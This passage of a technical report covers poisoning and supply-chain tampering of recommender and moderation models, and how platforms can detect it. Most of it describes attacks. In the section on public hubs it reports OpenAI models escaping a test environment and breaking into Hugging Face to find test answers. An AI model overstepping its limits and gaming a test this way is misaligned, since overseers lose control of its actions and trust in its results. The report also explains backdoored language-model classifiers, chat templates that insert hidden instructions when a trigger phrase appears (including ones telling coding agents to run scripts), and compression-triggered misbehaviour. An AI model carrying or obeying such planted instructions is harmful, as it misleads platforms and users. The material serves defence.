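These were laboratory tests, but attackers have also tried to skew live filters. Bursztein reports at least four large attempts on Gmail between late November 2017 and early 2018, in which spammers reported huge numbers of spam emails as legitimate. Google did not publish whether, or how much, this shifted the filter. Gmail combined several classifiers with a reputation system, so skewing one classifier would not necessarily have let the spam through. Microsoft said its filter was still blocking spam from the alleged Hotmail scheme. The two cases are good evidence that spammers attempt this on a large scale,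 but they don't show that it works.

### "Operation Google"

In September 2016, users of /pol/, a board on the anonymous forum 4chan, tried to poison Google's newly announced anti-trolling technology by using "Google" and "Skype" in place of ethnic slurs. If the campaign had worked, the technology might have missed the coded abuse or learned to flag harmless posts about Google.

*A Longitudinal Measurement Study of 4chan's Politically Incorrect Forum* (Hine, Onaolapo and colleagues, 2016) documents a campaign to poison a model. Use of the word "Google" on the board rose to more than five times its normal rate, but the burst was over within four days. On Twitter, one of the campaign's hashtags peaked at five tweets out of 3.3 million collected that day. The researchers measured the use of words and hashtags but did not test a classifier, so the study offers no evidence that any model changed.

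### Newer evidence on classifiers and language models

Careless label flipping tends to be visible. In *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026), flipping 20% of the labels on images of handwritten digits lowered a simple linear classifier's accuracy by about 7 percentage points. The accuracy of a random forest, which combines many decision trees, fell by less than 1 point.

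Carefully chosen label flips have a much larger effect. Dey and Islam (2026), in *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, reproduced an attack called FLIP on a collection of 50,000 small photographs in ten classes. FLIP leaves the images unchanged and chooses which labels to flip so that training on them has nearly the same effect as training on images that contain a trigger. With 3% of the labels flipped, the classifier labeled 99.7% of trucks as deer when a faint wave pattern covered the image. Its accuracy on ordinary images fell from 92.6% to 89.5%, a drop that a platform might attribute to a bad batch of labels.

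Hate-speech classifiers have proved somewhat harder to backdoor than film-review classifiers. *Strategic Sample Selection for Improved Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in Text Classification* (2025) used a writing style as the trigger and left all the labels correct. On hate speech, the attack never worked when 0.5% of the training examples were poisoned, and worked about 60% of the time at 10%. On film reviews, it worked almost every time with only 1% or 2% poisoned. Accuracy on normal text stayed around 90%, so an ordinary accuracy test would not have revealed even the heaviest poisoning. Someone reading the training examples would have been more likely to notice it.

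Language models used as moderators have the same weakness. *ToxScreen* (2026), a benchmark for detecting poisoned language models, includes models told to classify each message as safe or unsafe. The poisoned ones call a harmful message safe when the trigger is present. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) reports that an attacker needs a roughly fixed number of poisoned examples rather than a fixed share of the data. A large training set may therefore offer less protection than the percentages in the older studies suggest. The paper also notes that poisoned examples could enter through outside contractors who supply fine-tuning data.

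### When another model supplies the labels

Kaspersky's network was trained on labels from the company's main anti-spam engine, so attackers could influence it without forging labels. They only had to send messages that the engine would correctly label as spam. If such an engine mislabels messages, the network learns from those errors too.

Social media platforms are also automating review. *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings* (Wallace, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that by June 2026 language models had replaced human reviewers for about half of Meta's review requests, and that Meta was aiming for 90% or more in some categories by the end of the year. *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) reports that wrongly banned users can often appeal only to AI. If a platform trains on these decisions, a "corrected" label from an appeal may come from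 one model reviewing another's output.

Meta says its models make 13% fewer errors than human reviewers. A model that makes fewer errors can still produce worse training data if its errors are all of the same kind. Suppose 1,000 posts use a new slang word as a threat, and the labelling model labels them all as jokes. The next model then trains on 1,000 examples that consistently treat the word as harmless. Human reviewers would probably have disagreed about some of the posts, which would have been a warning. If the labelling model also labels the test set, the new model will score perfectly on these posts. Human labels on a random sample of posts can stop such errors from passing from one model to the next, provided the reviewers don't see the model's answer first.

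A backdoor can spread in the same way. If the labelling model labels posts containing the backdoor's trigger as safe, and enough of those posts are in the next model's training data, that model can learn to do the same.

### Honest changes that look like poisoning

A sudden shift in labels or decisions often has an innocent cause, such as new slang. Ali, Blackburn and Stringhini (2025), in *Evolving Hate Speech Online*, ran existing hate-speech models on newer posts and saw accuracy fall from 90% to 76%. The models had not changed, so this was data drift. When accuracy drops, engineers can run an old, frozen model on the new posts. If it also does worse, the posts have probably changed.

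Ali and colleagues also searched for new slurs automatically, by finding words used in similar ways to known slurs. Human reviewers rejected 36% of the results as harmless or irrelevant. A platform that skipped this review would have trained its filter to treat ordinary words as slurs, even without an attacker.

Policy changes can be even more abrupt. If a platform permits an insult that it used to ban, thousands of old labels become wrong overnight, and new labels contradict them just as flipped labels would. From outside, a looser policy can look like a corrupted model. In *Meta’s lax community standards have led to increased harassment*, Hutchinson (2026) reports a finding by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, that hateful comments on Facebook had quadrupled since 2025, and blames relaxed rules. Recording the policy version with each label lets an engineer distinguish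 a policy change from a corrupted model.

Honest people also disagree. The clearest measurements come from Community Notes, X's system for attaching corrections to misleading posts. Volunteers rate each proposed note, and the algorithm treats every rating as the sum of four parts:

$$\text{rating}\approx m+g_u+h_n+b_u\,b_n$$

Here $m$ is the average tendency to rate notes as helpful, $g_u$ is how generous rater $u$ is, and $h_n$ is how helpful note $n$ is. The last term multiplies the rater's lean, political or otherwise, by the note's, so it is large when both lean strongly the same way. X publishes a note if its estimated helpfulness is above 0.4 and its lean is small enough.

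Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, ran this algorithm on simulated ratings. Even when every rater was honest, it left more than 40% of the helpful notes unpublished if ratings were as sparse as real ones. When everyone rated every note, it missed only 1.3%. A platform that saw helpful notes going unpublished could easily mistake a shortage of ratings for sabotage.

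A single takedown is also weak evidence of an attack. In October 2026, Instagram suspended the account of No Kings, a US protest coalition, for about 90 minutes during a national day of action. According to Wallace, Meta first blamed unusually high activity, then said its automated protections had reacted wrongly to an AI tool reading profiles and posts in bursts.

### What a label audit can find

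A label audit looks for examples whose labels don't fit their content. One simple method turns each example into an embedding and counts how many of its nearest neighbours have a different label. Dey and Islam found that the source of the embeddings matters more than the method of comparison. They flipped labels to make a model classify dogs with the trigger as cats, then ran the neighbour check. The AUC was 0.55, barely better than guessing, with embeddings from the model trained on the poisoned labels, and 0.97 with embeddings from DINOv2, a public image model that had never seen those labels. The poisoned model had learned to place the mislabelled dogs among the cats, so their labels matched those of their neighbours.

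The best audit in the experiments compared each image with the average of its class. For trucks mislabelled as deer, deleting 6% of the training images and retraining cut the attack's success rate from 99.7% to 0.2%. For dogs and cats, it fell from 94.7% to 24.3%. A dog can look enough like a cat for a false label to seem plausible. Borderline hate-speech posts are probably closer to the dog-and-cat case, although the experiments covered only images.

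A good detection score can also be misleading. On the dog and cat labels, an established method called Confident Learning had a slightly higher AUC than the class-average audit, 0.959 against 0.951. But after deleting equal numbers of images and retraining, the attack still worked 67% of the time with Confident Learning, compared with 26% with the class-average audit. AUC measures the whole ranking, while an audit deletes only the examples at the top. Dey and Islam therefore judge an audit by the retrained model. A platform doesn't know an attacker's trigger, but it could compare audits by planting a harmless backdoor in a copy of the data.

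An attacker who knows how the audit works can choose label flips that don't stand out. The class-average audit found just 1.4% of the dog labels flipped by such an attacker. Attacks like the one on SpamBayes use only correct labels, so an audit of this kind has no wrong labels to find.

### Weighting reporters and delaying their reports

A platform can give more weight to reports from people whose past reports reviewers upheld. In the spam example, if each report from a new account counted as one-fifth of a report, the 300 false reports would count as 60 and the estimate would be 0.71, just above the threshold. An attacker can get around this by correctly reporting obvious spam for a few months before filing false reports.

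Some respondents in *Incorporating Procedural Fairness in Flag Submissions on Social Media Platforms* (2024) asked for a check that each report comes from a human. This would stop simple bots, but it would not have stopped the alleged Hotmail scheme, which hired people to do the reporting.

The EU's Digital Services Act gives approved organisations the status of trusted flagger, and *There is literally zero funding* (2026) found that this status makes platforms act faster and more often on their reports. Expert reporters are useful, but a mistake or a stolen login at one of these organisations can do more damage than an ordinary user's false report.

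Reputation systems can also break down completely if enough reporters are dishonest. Community Notes removes raters who often disagree with the final decisions. In simulations by Truong and colleagues, this worked while bad raters were rare, but failed once about 12% of raters (about 1,300 of 10,750) consistently marked down helpful notes. Without needing to coordinate, these raters shifted the consensus used to judge them, and the algorithm published no helpful notes. A platform can make this manipulation harder by scoring reporters against decisions from its own trained reviewers rather than against other users.

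Holding reports for two weeks before they enter the training data also helps, because it gives the platform time to suspend fake accounts, recover stolen ones and settle appeals. With that delay, Operation Google's burst would have ended long before the first of its posts reached a model. But a delay does little against accounts that the platform never catches, and most of the fake accounts in the NATO centre's 2025 test were still active after four weeks. The model would also learn about new scams two weeks late.

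The platform can partly avoid that drawback by sending reported posts to reviewers immediately and holding back only the training labels. Bursztein similarly advises platforms to assess whether a report is authentic and combine it with other signals before imposing a penalty. Meta told Brazil's electoral court in October 2026 that a person would review any automatic restriction on the presidential campaigns' advertising accounts within two hours.

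## What can be altered in a downloaded model, and which check catches it

An attacker who alters a model file doesn't need to influence any clicks, reports or labels, because the platform installs the change along with the model. Many downloaded models come as a folder of separate files. Others come as a single GGUF file that contains the weights, tokenizer, settings and chat template.

| Part | What an alteration could do | Check most likely to reveal it |
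|---|---|---|
| Weights | Promote chosen items, or pass posts that contain a trigger | Comparing digests if a third party altered them; testing behaviour if the publisher did |
| Tokenizer | Make the model misread a slur, a brand name or an item code | Comparing it with the publisher's tokenizer |
| Configuration | Swap output labels, or cut long posts short | Comparing it line by line with the original |
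| Chat template | Add a hidden instruction when a certain phrase appears | Comparing it line by line with the original |
| Loading code | Run malware, or adjust scores after the model computes them | Reading the code, or refusing to run it |
| Adapter | Anything that altered weights could do | Testing it together with its base model |
| Compressed copy | Behave differently from the full-size model | Testing the compressed file itself |

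### Pinning, digests and signatures

The owner of a model hub repository can replace its files at any time, and loading software normally fetches the newest ones. *Pinning* means requesting one exact version by its identifier, so later uploads don't reach production unnoticed.

A pinned version can still be malicious. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) describes two models from an account called Mir2k with a Windows program hidden at the end of the file. According to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026), the account updated the chat template on 26 November so that the models began every reply with a command to unpack and run the program. Someone who had pinned an earlier version would have avoided the command but kept the hidden program.

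Pinning also covers only the files in the repository. In May 2026, attackers posted a fake copy of Privacy Filter, an OpenAI model that removes personal information from text. The Hacker News' *Fake OpenAI Privacy Filter Repo Hits #1 on Hugging Face* (2026) explains that the fake copy's loading code fetched a command from a public text-sharing site. The attackers could therefore change what the code ran without changing the repository.

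A *digest* is a short fingerprint computed from a file. Changing any byte changes the digest, so two files with the same digest are, for practical purposes, identical. KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) describes using a digest to check a model on Ollama, another site that distributes models. Ollama's listed digest matched that of a malicious file in Düzgün's analysis, so KIberblick could identify the file without downloading it. A mismatch would have been much less informative, because the attacker could have caused one by changing a single byte.

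To confirm that a file is genuine, a platform needs the publisher's digest from a source the attacker doesn't control. The page offering the fake Privacy Filter could have listed a correct digest for every fake file. A matching digest would then have shown only that the platform had downloaded the fake correctly.

A digital signature links a digest to a publisher, who signs it with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can verify the signature. A valid signature shows that someone holding the secret key signed exactly these bytes. It does not show that the training data was clean or that the model makes sound decisions, and a publisher who plants a backdoor in a model can still sign that model.

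Signatures are also often missing. Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, note that people redistribute GGUF files without signatures or any record of who built them. The original developers usually release full-size weights, and volunteers make most of the compressed copies that people run. A developer's signature on the original weights cannot be used to verify a volunteer's copy.

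### A recommender with a backdoor from its provider

Wu, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Attacking Pre-trained Recommendation*, tested what a dishonest provider could do to a recommender. The provider trains a model on its own users' clicks and gives it to a smaller platform that sells the same items to different users. To plant a backdoor, the provider finds points in real histories where the next item is in the same category as one of its target items. Half the time, it replaces the real item with a target.

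The experiment used two shopping datasets, CIKM and AliEC, with 300 target items in catalogues of more than 100,000. On CIKM, the targets' top-five hit rate rose from 0.002 with a clean pre-trained model to 0.649 with the backdoored one, a factor of about 325. On AliEC, it rose from 0.010 to 0.789, a factor of about 79. The paper's claim of "hundreds of times" therefore holds only on CIKM when the comparison is with a clean pre-trained model.

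These hit rates appear to be percentages averaged over the 300 targets, since some of the top-ten values are above 1. If so, the highest possible top-five value is 5/300, or 1.67%, and the strongest attack in the paper reached 1.649. The result of 0.649% on CIKM would then mean that target items filled this many of the five places in an average list:

$$300 \times 0.00649 \approx 1.9$$

With the clean model, they filled about 0.006 places. A change this large would stand out in exposure counts, but a provider with only one product to promote could plant a much smaller one.

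The platform might also have inspected the model less closely because it performed so well. The backdoored recommender was six to eight times as accurate as one the platform trained on its own data. However, on CIKM the provider had 2 million clicks to train on and the platform had 200,000, so this comparison doesn't show how much the backdoor reduced accuracy.

Platforms often fine-tune a downloaded model on their own data, but this does not reliably remove a backdoor. Wu and colleagues found that fine-tuning reduced the targets' hit rate by 30% on CIKM and 19% on AliEC when the attack was aimed at all users. In attacks aimed at one group, the hit rate among men on CIKM fell from 0.755 to 0.033 after fine-tuning, but among users aged 20 to 30 on AliEC it stayed at 0.272.

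Some platforms leave the model's weights unchanged and train only a small add-on that turns each user's profile into extra inputs for the model. Wu and colleagues designed another version of the attack for these platforms, in which the provider first trains such an add-on with its own users, then trains the backdoor to work with it. On CIKM, after the platform had trained its own add-on, the targets' hit rate was 0.725 in the chosen group and 0.064 among everyone else.

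Wu and colleagues suggest training a small model on the platform's own data and comparing the two models' hit rates for items. The platform doesn't need a clean copy of the downloaded model, which it is unlikely to have. A clean pre-trained model will also differ from a small local one on many items, so a difference is a reason to investigate rather than proof of a backdoor.

Later research has moved to language models. AlignPoison, for example, attacks recommenders built on them, but through poisoned user histories rather than a provider's finished model. Attacks on moderation models are also easier to study now that researchers have a large collection of backdoored classifiers to test.

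### Searching the weights for a trigger

*ToxScreen*, released in July 2026, contains roughly 800 backdoored language models with 1 billion to 70 billion weights, including the poisoned safety classifiers mentioned earlier. The defender has the weights and knows which behaviour to worry about, but has no training data and no clean model for comparison. A platform that downloads a moderation model from an unfamiliar publisher is in a similar position.

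The simplest search was the most successful. The researchers took about 24,000 random tokens (words and word fragments) from the model's vocabulary and added the real trigger to the list. They inserted each candidate into about 150 test prompts and ranked the candidates by how often they caused the bad behaviour. This takes about 3.6 million runs per model. The real trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack, and in the top three in 17.

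A real defender would not know to put the trigger on the list. If the trigger is a single token, the defender could try the whole vocabulary, but longer triggers are much harder to find. Even 24,000 tokens form 576 million ordered pairs, and each pair would need its own set of test prompts. Three methods that used the model's gradients to search for the trigger never found it. They tended to find strings that broke the model's rules but were unrelated to the backdoor.

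A high rank can also be meaningless. The trigger ranked first on the classifier built from Qwen3-4B, but this was not evidence of a backdoor, because 97% of the random candidates changed the answer from unsafe to safe. On the classifier built from OLMo-3-7B, the real trigger ranked 23rd. The search would still have been worthwhile, because a moderation model that changes its answer when almost any word is added is unfit for use.

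The researchers separated real triggers from strings that merely break the rules by measuring how strongly each candidate suppresses the link between the input and the weights responsible for the behaviour. Keeping only candidates with strong suppression removed most of the false leads and retained nearly all the planted triggers. The method still depends on someone having thought of the right candidate.

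Backdoors triggered by a topic may be easier to find by accident. One model that learned to misbehave on phrases referring to Joe Biden also misbehaved on phrases referring to Donald Trump and Barack Obama, in up to 97% of cases. A test that included any well-known American politician might have exposed the backdoor.

General benchmarks are a poor substitute for targeted tests. The altered model's average scores on four of them stayed within roughly 2.5% of a matched clean model's. Scores on one truthfulness benchmark shifted by up to 10%, but a defender would need the clean model to detect this.

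Passing a behaviour test shows only that the model behaved acceptably on the inputs in the test. A platform can improve its chances of catching an alteration by including likely triggers, such as best-selling products, brand names and the names of politicians. The next section explains how to choose these inputs and compare the results with the old model's.

### Tokenizers and configuration

The tokenizer gives the model a number for each token. If someone swapped the numbers assigned to a slur and a harmless word, a moderation model would treat each word as the other, even with its weights intact. In a generative recommender, swapping the codes of two products would make the model recommend one in place of the other.

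Tokenizing is deterministic, so the downloaded tokenizer and the publisher's should produce identical token IDs from the same text. Running both on a day's posts is quick, but it reveals an altered entry only if the affected word appears in those posts. Comparing the tokenizer files checks every entry.

The configuration holds settings such as the names of the output labels and the maximum length of the input. If someone lowered the maximum from 2,000 tokens to 200, the model would never read the end of a long post, and spammers could put their links there. Short test posts would give the same results as before. Configuration files are usually short, so they are easy to compare line by line with the originals.

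Reviewing each file separately can miss changes that depend on two files. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (Arif, Lou and Zheng, 2026) describes an attack that alters a configuration file and a *wrapper*, a script that prepares the model's inputs and tidies its outputs. The wrapper contained a hidden marker, and the configuration file contained a matching digest. When both were present and intact, the wrapper changed the model's finished answer. The researchers tested this on fifteen models without changing any weights.

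The wrapper also needs a secret key at runtime, which an outside attacker would normally have no way to put on a platform's server. So the experiment is better evidence that a scan of one file can miss a change than that platforms face this particular attack. A comparison with a trusted original would show the extra code in the wrapper whether or not it ever ran.

### Chat templates

A language model used for moderation receives the platform's policy and the user's post through its chat template, which runs on every request. Fogel and colleagues added fewer than ten lines to the templates of existing models. When a user's message contained a chosen phrase, the new lines put a hidden instruction at the start of the prompt, ahead of the operator's instructions. Without the phrase, the altered template produced text identical to the original's.

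The test covered eighteen models from seven families. Each model answered 500 factual questions under each of four conditions, with a clean or altered template and with or without the trigger phrase. Average accuracy was 90% with the clean template and no phrase. Adding only the phrase, or altering only the template, changed accuracy by less than 2 points on average. With both, accuracy fell to 15%.

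The wrong answers were fluent and plausible. For example, one model answered "medicine" instead of "the priesthood" when asked what Nikola Tesla's father had planned for his son. In another experiment, the hidden instruction was to include a link chosen by the attacker, and models did so about 90% of the time when the link was visible. The results varied little across four programs commonly used to run models.

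Fogel and colleagues did not test ranking or moderation, but their method should work on any moderation system that passes posts to the model as user messages, because a spammer could include the trigger phrase in a post. The hidden instruction might tell the model to classify such posts as acceptable. The method would not affect a recommender or classifier that doesn't use a chat template, and most older designs don't.

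Models that followed instructions more faithfully also tended to be more vulnerable. The study doesn't establish a causal link, but one is plausible because the attack works by giving the model an instruction. A platform can't assume that a more capable moderation model would ignore that instruction.

Behaviour tests will miss this kind of change unless a test post happens to contain the phrase. Comparing the two template files shows the added lines even when nobody knows the phrase.

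The comparison has to use the template inside the downloaded file, because a hub's web page can display a clean template while the file contains a malicious one (Pillar Security, 2025). Pillar Security reported the problem in June 2025 to Hugging Face and the developer of LM Studio, a program for running models locally. According to Pillar Security, both left it to users to vet the models they download.

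Many companies change templates for good reasons, such as adding safety instructions. Fogel and colleagues think that comparing each template with the developer's original would therefore raise too many false alarms to be practical at large scale. This is a bigger problem for a hub than for a single platform, which can approve its customised template once and compare every later version with the approved one.

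A hub could also review each distinct template instead of each model. Fogel and colleagues counted about 180,000 repositories with GGUF files on Hugging Face in April 2026, but only 3,130 distinct templates. At ten minutes each, reading them all would take one person about 13 working weeks. An automatic scanner could first flag templates that check a user's message for a particular phrase and then add instructions, but an attacker who expected the scan could disguise the pattern.

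A malicious template can also run code on the server. Cyber Security News describes a flaw in SGLang, a program for serving language models, that allowed this through its reranking service. Reranking puts a list of candidates in a better order, so search and recommendation systems are likely to use it. Restricting what templates can execute fixes this flaw, but it doesn't stop a template from adding hidden instructions, because templates normally add text to the prompt.

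### Loading code, safe formats and scanners

Some models need their own Python code to load. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026) found such code in 36,697 of about 2.1 million Hugging Face repositories (1.74%). Most of these models generate text, but 13% are for feature extraction, which includes the encoders that turn items into embeddings. Once the user allows it, the code runs with the same access to the machine as any other Python program.

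Weight files can also carry code. An older Python format called pickle can run commands when a program opens the file. A weights-only format such as Safetensors prevents this by storing the weights as plain data, but the weights themselves may still contain a backdoor. In *免費本地AI藏致命木馬*, 黃 (2026) relays a warning from Spectrum Security that models in this format still depend on separate configuration files, which an attacker can alter.

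Scanners look for known signs of malicious code. In March 2026, a security researcher found a fake Qwen2 language model on Hugging Face that gave an attacker remote control of the computer that opened it. *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* (2026) reports that every scanner on the site had either found no issue or not yet finished, and that people had downloaded the file 108 times. A size check would have caught it, because the file was only 10.2 KB and a real language model takes up hundreds of megabytes or more.

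Siddiq and colleagues tried four scanners that are used to assess models on Hugging Face and mainly look for malware hidden in model files. The scanners found nothing in the Python code that runs when a model loads. General code checkers raised many more warnings, but 78% of one checker's findings on Hugging Face concerned a single minor coding habit. None of these tools is designed to recognise a line that adds 0.1 to the score of one seller's products, because the line is ordinary arithmetic. To catch it, a person has to read the code and ask why the line is there.

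A check is also useless if the file can change between the check and loading. Infosecurity Magazine's *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* describes several flaws in Diffusers, a Hugging Face library with about seven million downloads a month. The library was supposed to refuse custom code unless the user had allowed it, but it ran that check and loaded the code at different points.

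In one of the flaws, the library checked the configuration it received from one request to the hub, then loaded the code after a second request. An attacker who changed the repository in the roughly 0.3 seconds between them could get unapproved code to run. The security company Zafran, which found the flaws, pointed out that briefly changing a popular repository and then changing it back would catch some users by chance. Pinning should prevent this attack, because both requests would then be for the same version.

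Pinning would not have prevented the others. In one, an unusual file name let code pass the check, and in another the library skipped the check when it loaded a copy already on the user's machine. Hugging Face fixed these flaws on 1 May 2026, in version 0.38.0, by moving the check to the step that loads the code. Zafran also reported a similar flaw in Transformers, the Hugging Face library that many language-model projects use.

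A platform can avoid much of this risk by downloading a model once on an isolated machine, recording the digest of every file, and copying only those files to production. The production servers then don't need to contact the hub, but they still need an up-to-date loading library, as the flaw with local copies shows.

### Adapters and compressed copies

An *adapter* is a small file of changes to a model's weights. A team might download one to make a general language model better at moderating posts in Turkish. Adding or replacing an adapter doesn't change the base model's digest, so a platform that records only that digest would not notice. The platform should record the digests of both files and test the two together, since an adapter works only in combination with a base model.

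Adapters can carry malware too. Ali (2026), in *Malicious ML Model Report*, found two adapter files in pickle format that, when opened, searched the computer for sensitive files and contacted outside servers. Hugging Face had flagged the repository as unsafe, but anyone could still download it when Ali reported it. A weights-only format would have prevented that attack, but it would not stop an adapter whose weights make the model approve certain posts.

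*Quantizing* a model compresses it by rounding its weights so that they take up less memory. Suppose a simple filter removes a post if two weights add up to more than 0.7, and both weights are 0.4. The total is 0.8, so the filter removes the post. If quantization rounds each weight to the nearest whole number, both become 0 and the filter keeps the post. Real quantization rounds much more finely, but a language model has billions of weights, and small rounding errors across them can add up.

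*Mind the Gap* shows that an attacker can plan these errors by training a language model to misbehave only after it is compressed to GGUF. The researchers tested the attack on three popular models and nine types of compression. The difference in behavior between the full-size and compressed models was as high as 88.7 percentage points for writing insecure code, 85.0 for inserting content the attacker chose, and 30.1 for refusing harmless requests.

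Digests give little direct help here, because even an untampered compressed copy has a different digest from the original. Compressing the official weights in-house protects a platform from a dishonest volunteer but not from a dishonest publisher, because in this attack the publisher has prepared the full-size weights to go wrong when someone rounds them. The platform has to test the compressed file it will run, even if the full-size model has passed every test.

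### What has happened on public hubs

*Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) dates the most serious known breach of a model hub to 9 to 13 July 2026. OpenAI models undergoing a test of their hacking ability escaped from their restricted environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems to look for the test answers in its datasets. They got in through a malicious dataset, partly by exploiting how Hugging Face processed the dataset's configuration.

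Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or hosted applications. The company made a stronger statement about its own software packages, which it had "verified clean". Given their apparent goal, the attackers had no reason to alter anyone's model. A platform that had recorded its models' digests before 9 July could also check for itself by downloading the same versions again and comparing their digests with the recorded ones.

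Düzgün's November scan of all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face found five malicious ones, which had been downloaded 2,428 times in total. All five contained GGUF models, so it is probably fairer to compare them with the 226,310 GGUF repositories that Faisal (2026) reports in *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan*. Even among those, the scan found only about one malicious repository in 45,000.

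Three of the five repositories used the kind of template attack that Fogel and colleagues had studied. When a user typed "What is", the template told AI coding agents to download and run a script. Attackers are therefore already using hidden instructions with triggers, although here they used them to install malware. Hugging Face had disabled all five by 29 November, but KIberblick notes that people who had already downloaded the models still had the files.

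Other counts are higher because they measure different things. The Next Web (2026) reports that the security company Protect AI examined more than four million models and found about 352,000 unsafe or suspicious issues in 51,700 of them (about 1.3%), but an issue can be a risky file format rather than an attack. *Canary*, an undated web page about a template scanner, reports 24 malicious templates in 185,000 GGUF models. That figure is worth following up, but it is weaker evidence than a report that identifies the files.

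Download numbers are a poor guide to safety. The fake Privacy Filter reached the top of Hugging Face's trending list with about 244,000 downloads in 18 hours, although the attackers may have inflated the figure. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) reports that the attackers copied the real model's description almost word for word. The fake model installed a program that stole browser data and cryptocurrency wallets.

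None of these incidents is a confirmed case of someone altering a hub file to shift recommendations or moderation decisions. Where the payload is known, the attackers wanted credentials, money or control of a computer.

That is only modestly reassuring, because malware is much easier to find. Scanners look for signs such as contact with a server or a program left on the disk, and a model that ranks one brand slightly too high shows neither. Fogel and colleagues uploaded several models with altered templates to Hugging Face and published results for one of them. The site's scans raised no warning on that model.

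There may also be little demand for such attacks so far. An attacker who alters a hub file has to wait for a platform to choose it, then hope the change survives fine-tuning and testing. Someone who wants to promote a product on a particular site can buy fake engagement instead. Demand could grow as more platforms build on the same few open models, because a single altered file could then reach many of them.

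## Comparing a new model with the old one before release

Poisoned data and altered files do harm by changing a model's decisions. A platform can look for such changes before a release by running the old and new models on the same inputs. The procedure has six steps:

1. Freeze a reference set, a fixed collection of inputs that engineers run on every version.
2. Run the old and new models on it under the same conditions.
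3. Compare their decisions one by one.
4. Break the changes down by slice, such as one language or product category.
5. Do a shadow run, in which the new model processes live traffic but its decisions take no effect.
6. Block the release if a change exceeds limits set in advance.

Comparing only overall accuracy can miss targeted poisoning. *MetaPoison* (2020) trained 72 image classifiers at each of three poisoning levels (none, 0.5% and 5%). Accuracy on held-out images levelled off at about 80% at all three levels, although heavier poisoning made the attack clearly more successful.

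### Building the reference set

Bursztein, drawing on Gmail's experience with false reports, recommends a "golden dataset" of known attacks and normal content that a new classifier must handle correctly before launch. For a moderation model, a set of 5,000 posts might look like this:

| Part | Posts | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cases | 2,000 | Random posts, plus plain violations confirmed by reviewers |
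| Known attacks | 500 | Past spam campaigns, coded slurs, violating posts with likely triggers added |
| Borderline cases | 1,500 | Posts that scored near the threshold, successful appeals |
| Rare languages | 1,000 | 200 posts in each of five languages |

A random sample would contain too few posts in rare languages. A language that accounts for 0.1% of traffic would contribute about five posts to a sample of 5,000.

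Borderline cases are the hardest to label. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) describes a test set built from posts on the social network Bluesky. Its two annotators disagreed on 163 moderated posts, 120 "near-moderated" ones, 31 random ones and none of the safe ones. A third annotator settled most of these disagreements. Posts that annotators disagree on can still be useful in a reference set, because engineers can see that the new model's decision differs from the old one's without knowing which is right.

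For a recommender, engineers run both models on a reference set of user histories and compare the resulting lists. An attack's promotion of a product can depend on a trigger item, so some histories should end in popular products. Taking 100 histories for each of the 1,000 best-sellers requires 100,000 runs per model. An attack as strong as AlignPoison's on industrial products, with 0.5% of the data poisoned, would add its target to roughly 37 of the 100 lists for the trigger item. A newly fashionable product could also spread through the lists this suddenly.

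Smaller test sets are quicker to run. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, recommend dropping cases whose scores are unlikely to change. They ran an 8-billion-parameter Llama model ten times on 12,032 exam questions, with some randomness in its answers, and its score never changed on 5,604 of them. The remaining questions included 86% to 89% of those whose scores changed when the researchers compressed the model.

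That saving is risky when looking for a backdoor. A model's decisions on plain violations rarely change by chance, and those are the posts an attacker most wants the model to allow. A changed decision on one of them is also easier to interpret than one on a borderline post.

### Who sees the set, and how to refresh it

The people who select training data should not see the individual test cases. An engineer who sees that the new model failed on 12 posts may add them to the training data, and the next model could then pass the test by memorising them. An attacker with access to the test set could design changes that don't affect the model's results on those cases. A small separate team can hold the set, report only totals for each slice, and keep the posts and close copies of them out of training.

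The labels also need to be independent of the training labels, which they were not when Kaspersky poisoned its own spam filter.

The test set will go out of date as slang, products and scams change. Engineers can keep a fixed core and replace, say, a tenth of the remaining cases every three months, saving each version. At each change, they run the old model on both versions. If it flags 48% of the posts in the outgoing version and 51% in the incoming one, the 3-point difference comes from the change in posts. Without that run, an engineer might attribute the difference to the next model.

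When a moderation policy changes, the correct labels for some posts change too. For *Case as Judge*, 20 expert moderators labelled posts from the Chinese platform RedNotes, and the researchers also recorded which posts would be exempt under a revised rule. Each post has one label for the old policy and one for the new. A platform that labels posts under both policies can check whether a new model changes only the decisions that the revised rule requires it to change.

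### Running both models under the same conditions

Each model should run with its production files and settings, including its tokenizer, chat template and thresholds. *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* (2026) recommends rolling back a model and everything it depends on as a single unit. It makes sense to compare them as a unit too, because changing a threshold can alter as many decisions as changing the weights.

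Some decisions will change even if the model doesn't. When Kübler and colleagues ran the same Llama model twice on about 25,000 questions, 1.3% of its answers switched between right and wrong. When they moved it to a different type of processor, 2.7% switched. Computers round numbers as they calculate, and tiny differences in rounding can lead a language model to choose a different word. A platform can measure this noise in its own system by running the old model twice on the reference set.

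Retraining adds more variation, as Xu and Yang found with embeddings. A platform can measure this variation by retraining the old model on its original data with different random starting values and counting how many decisions change. This takes a lot of computing power for a large model, but the platform does not have to do it before every release.

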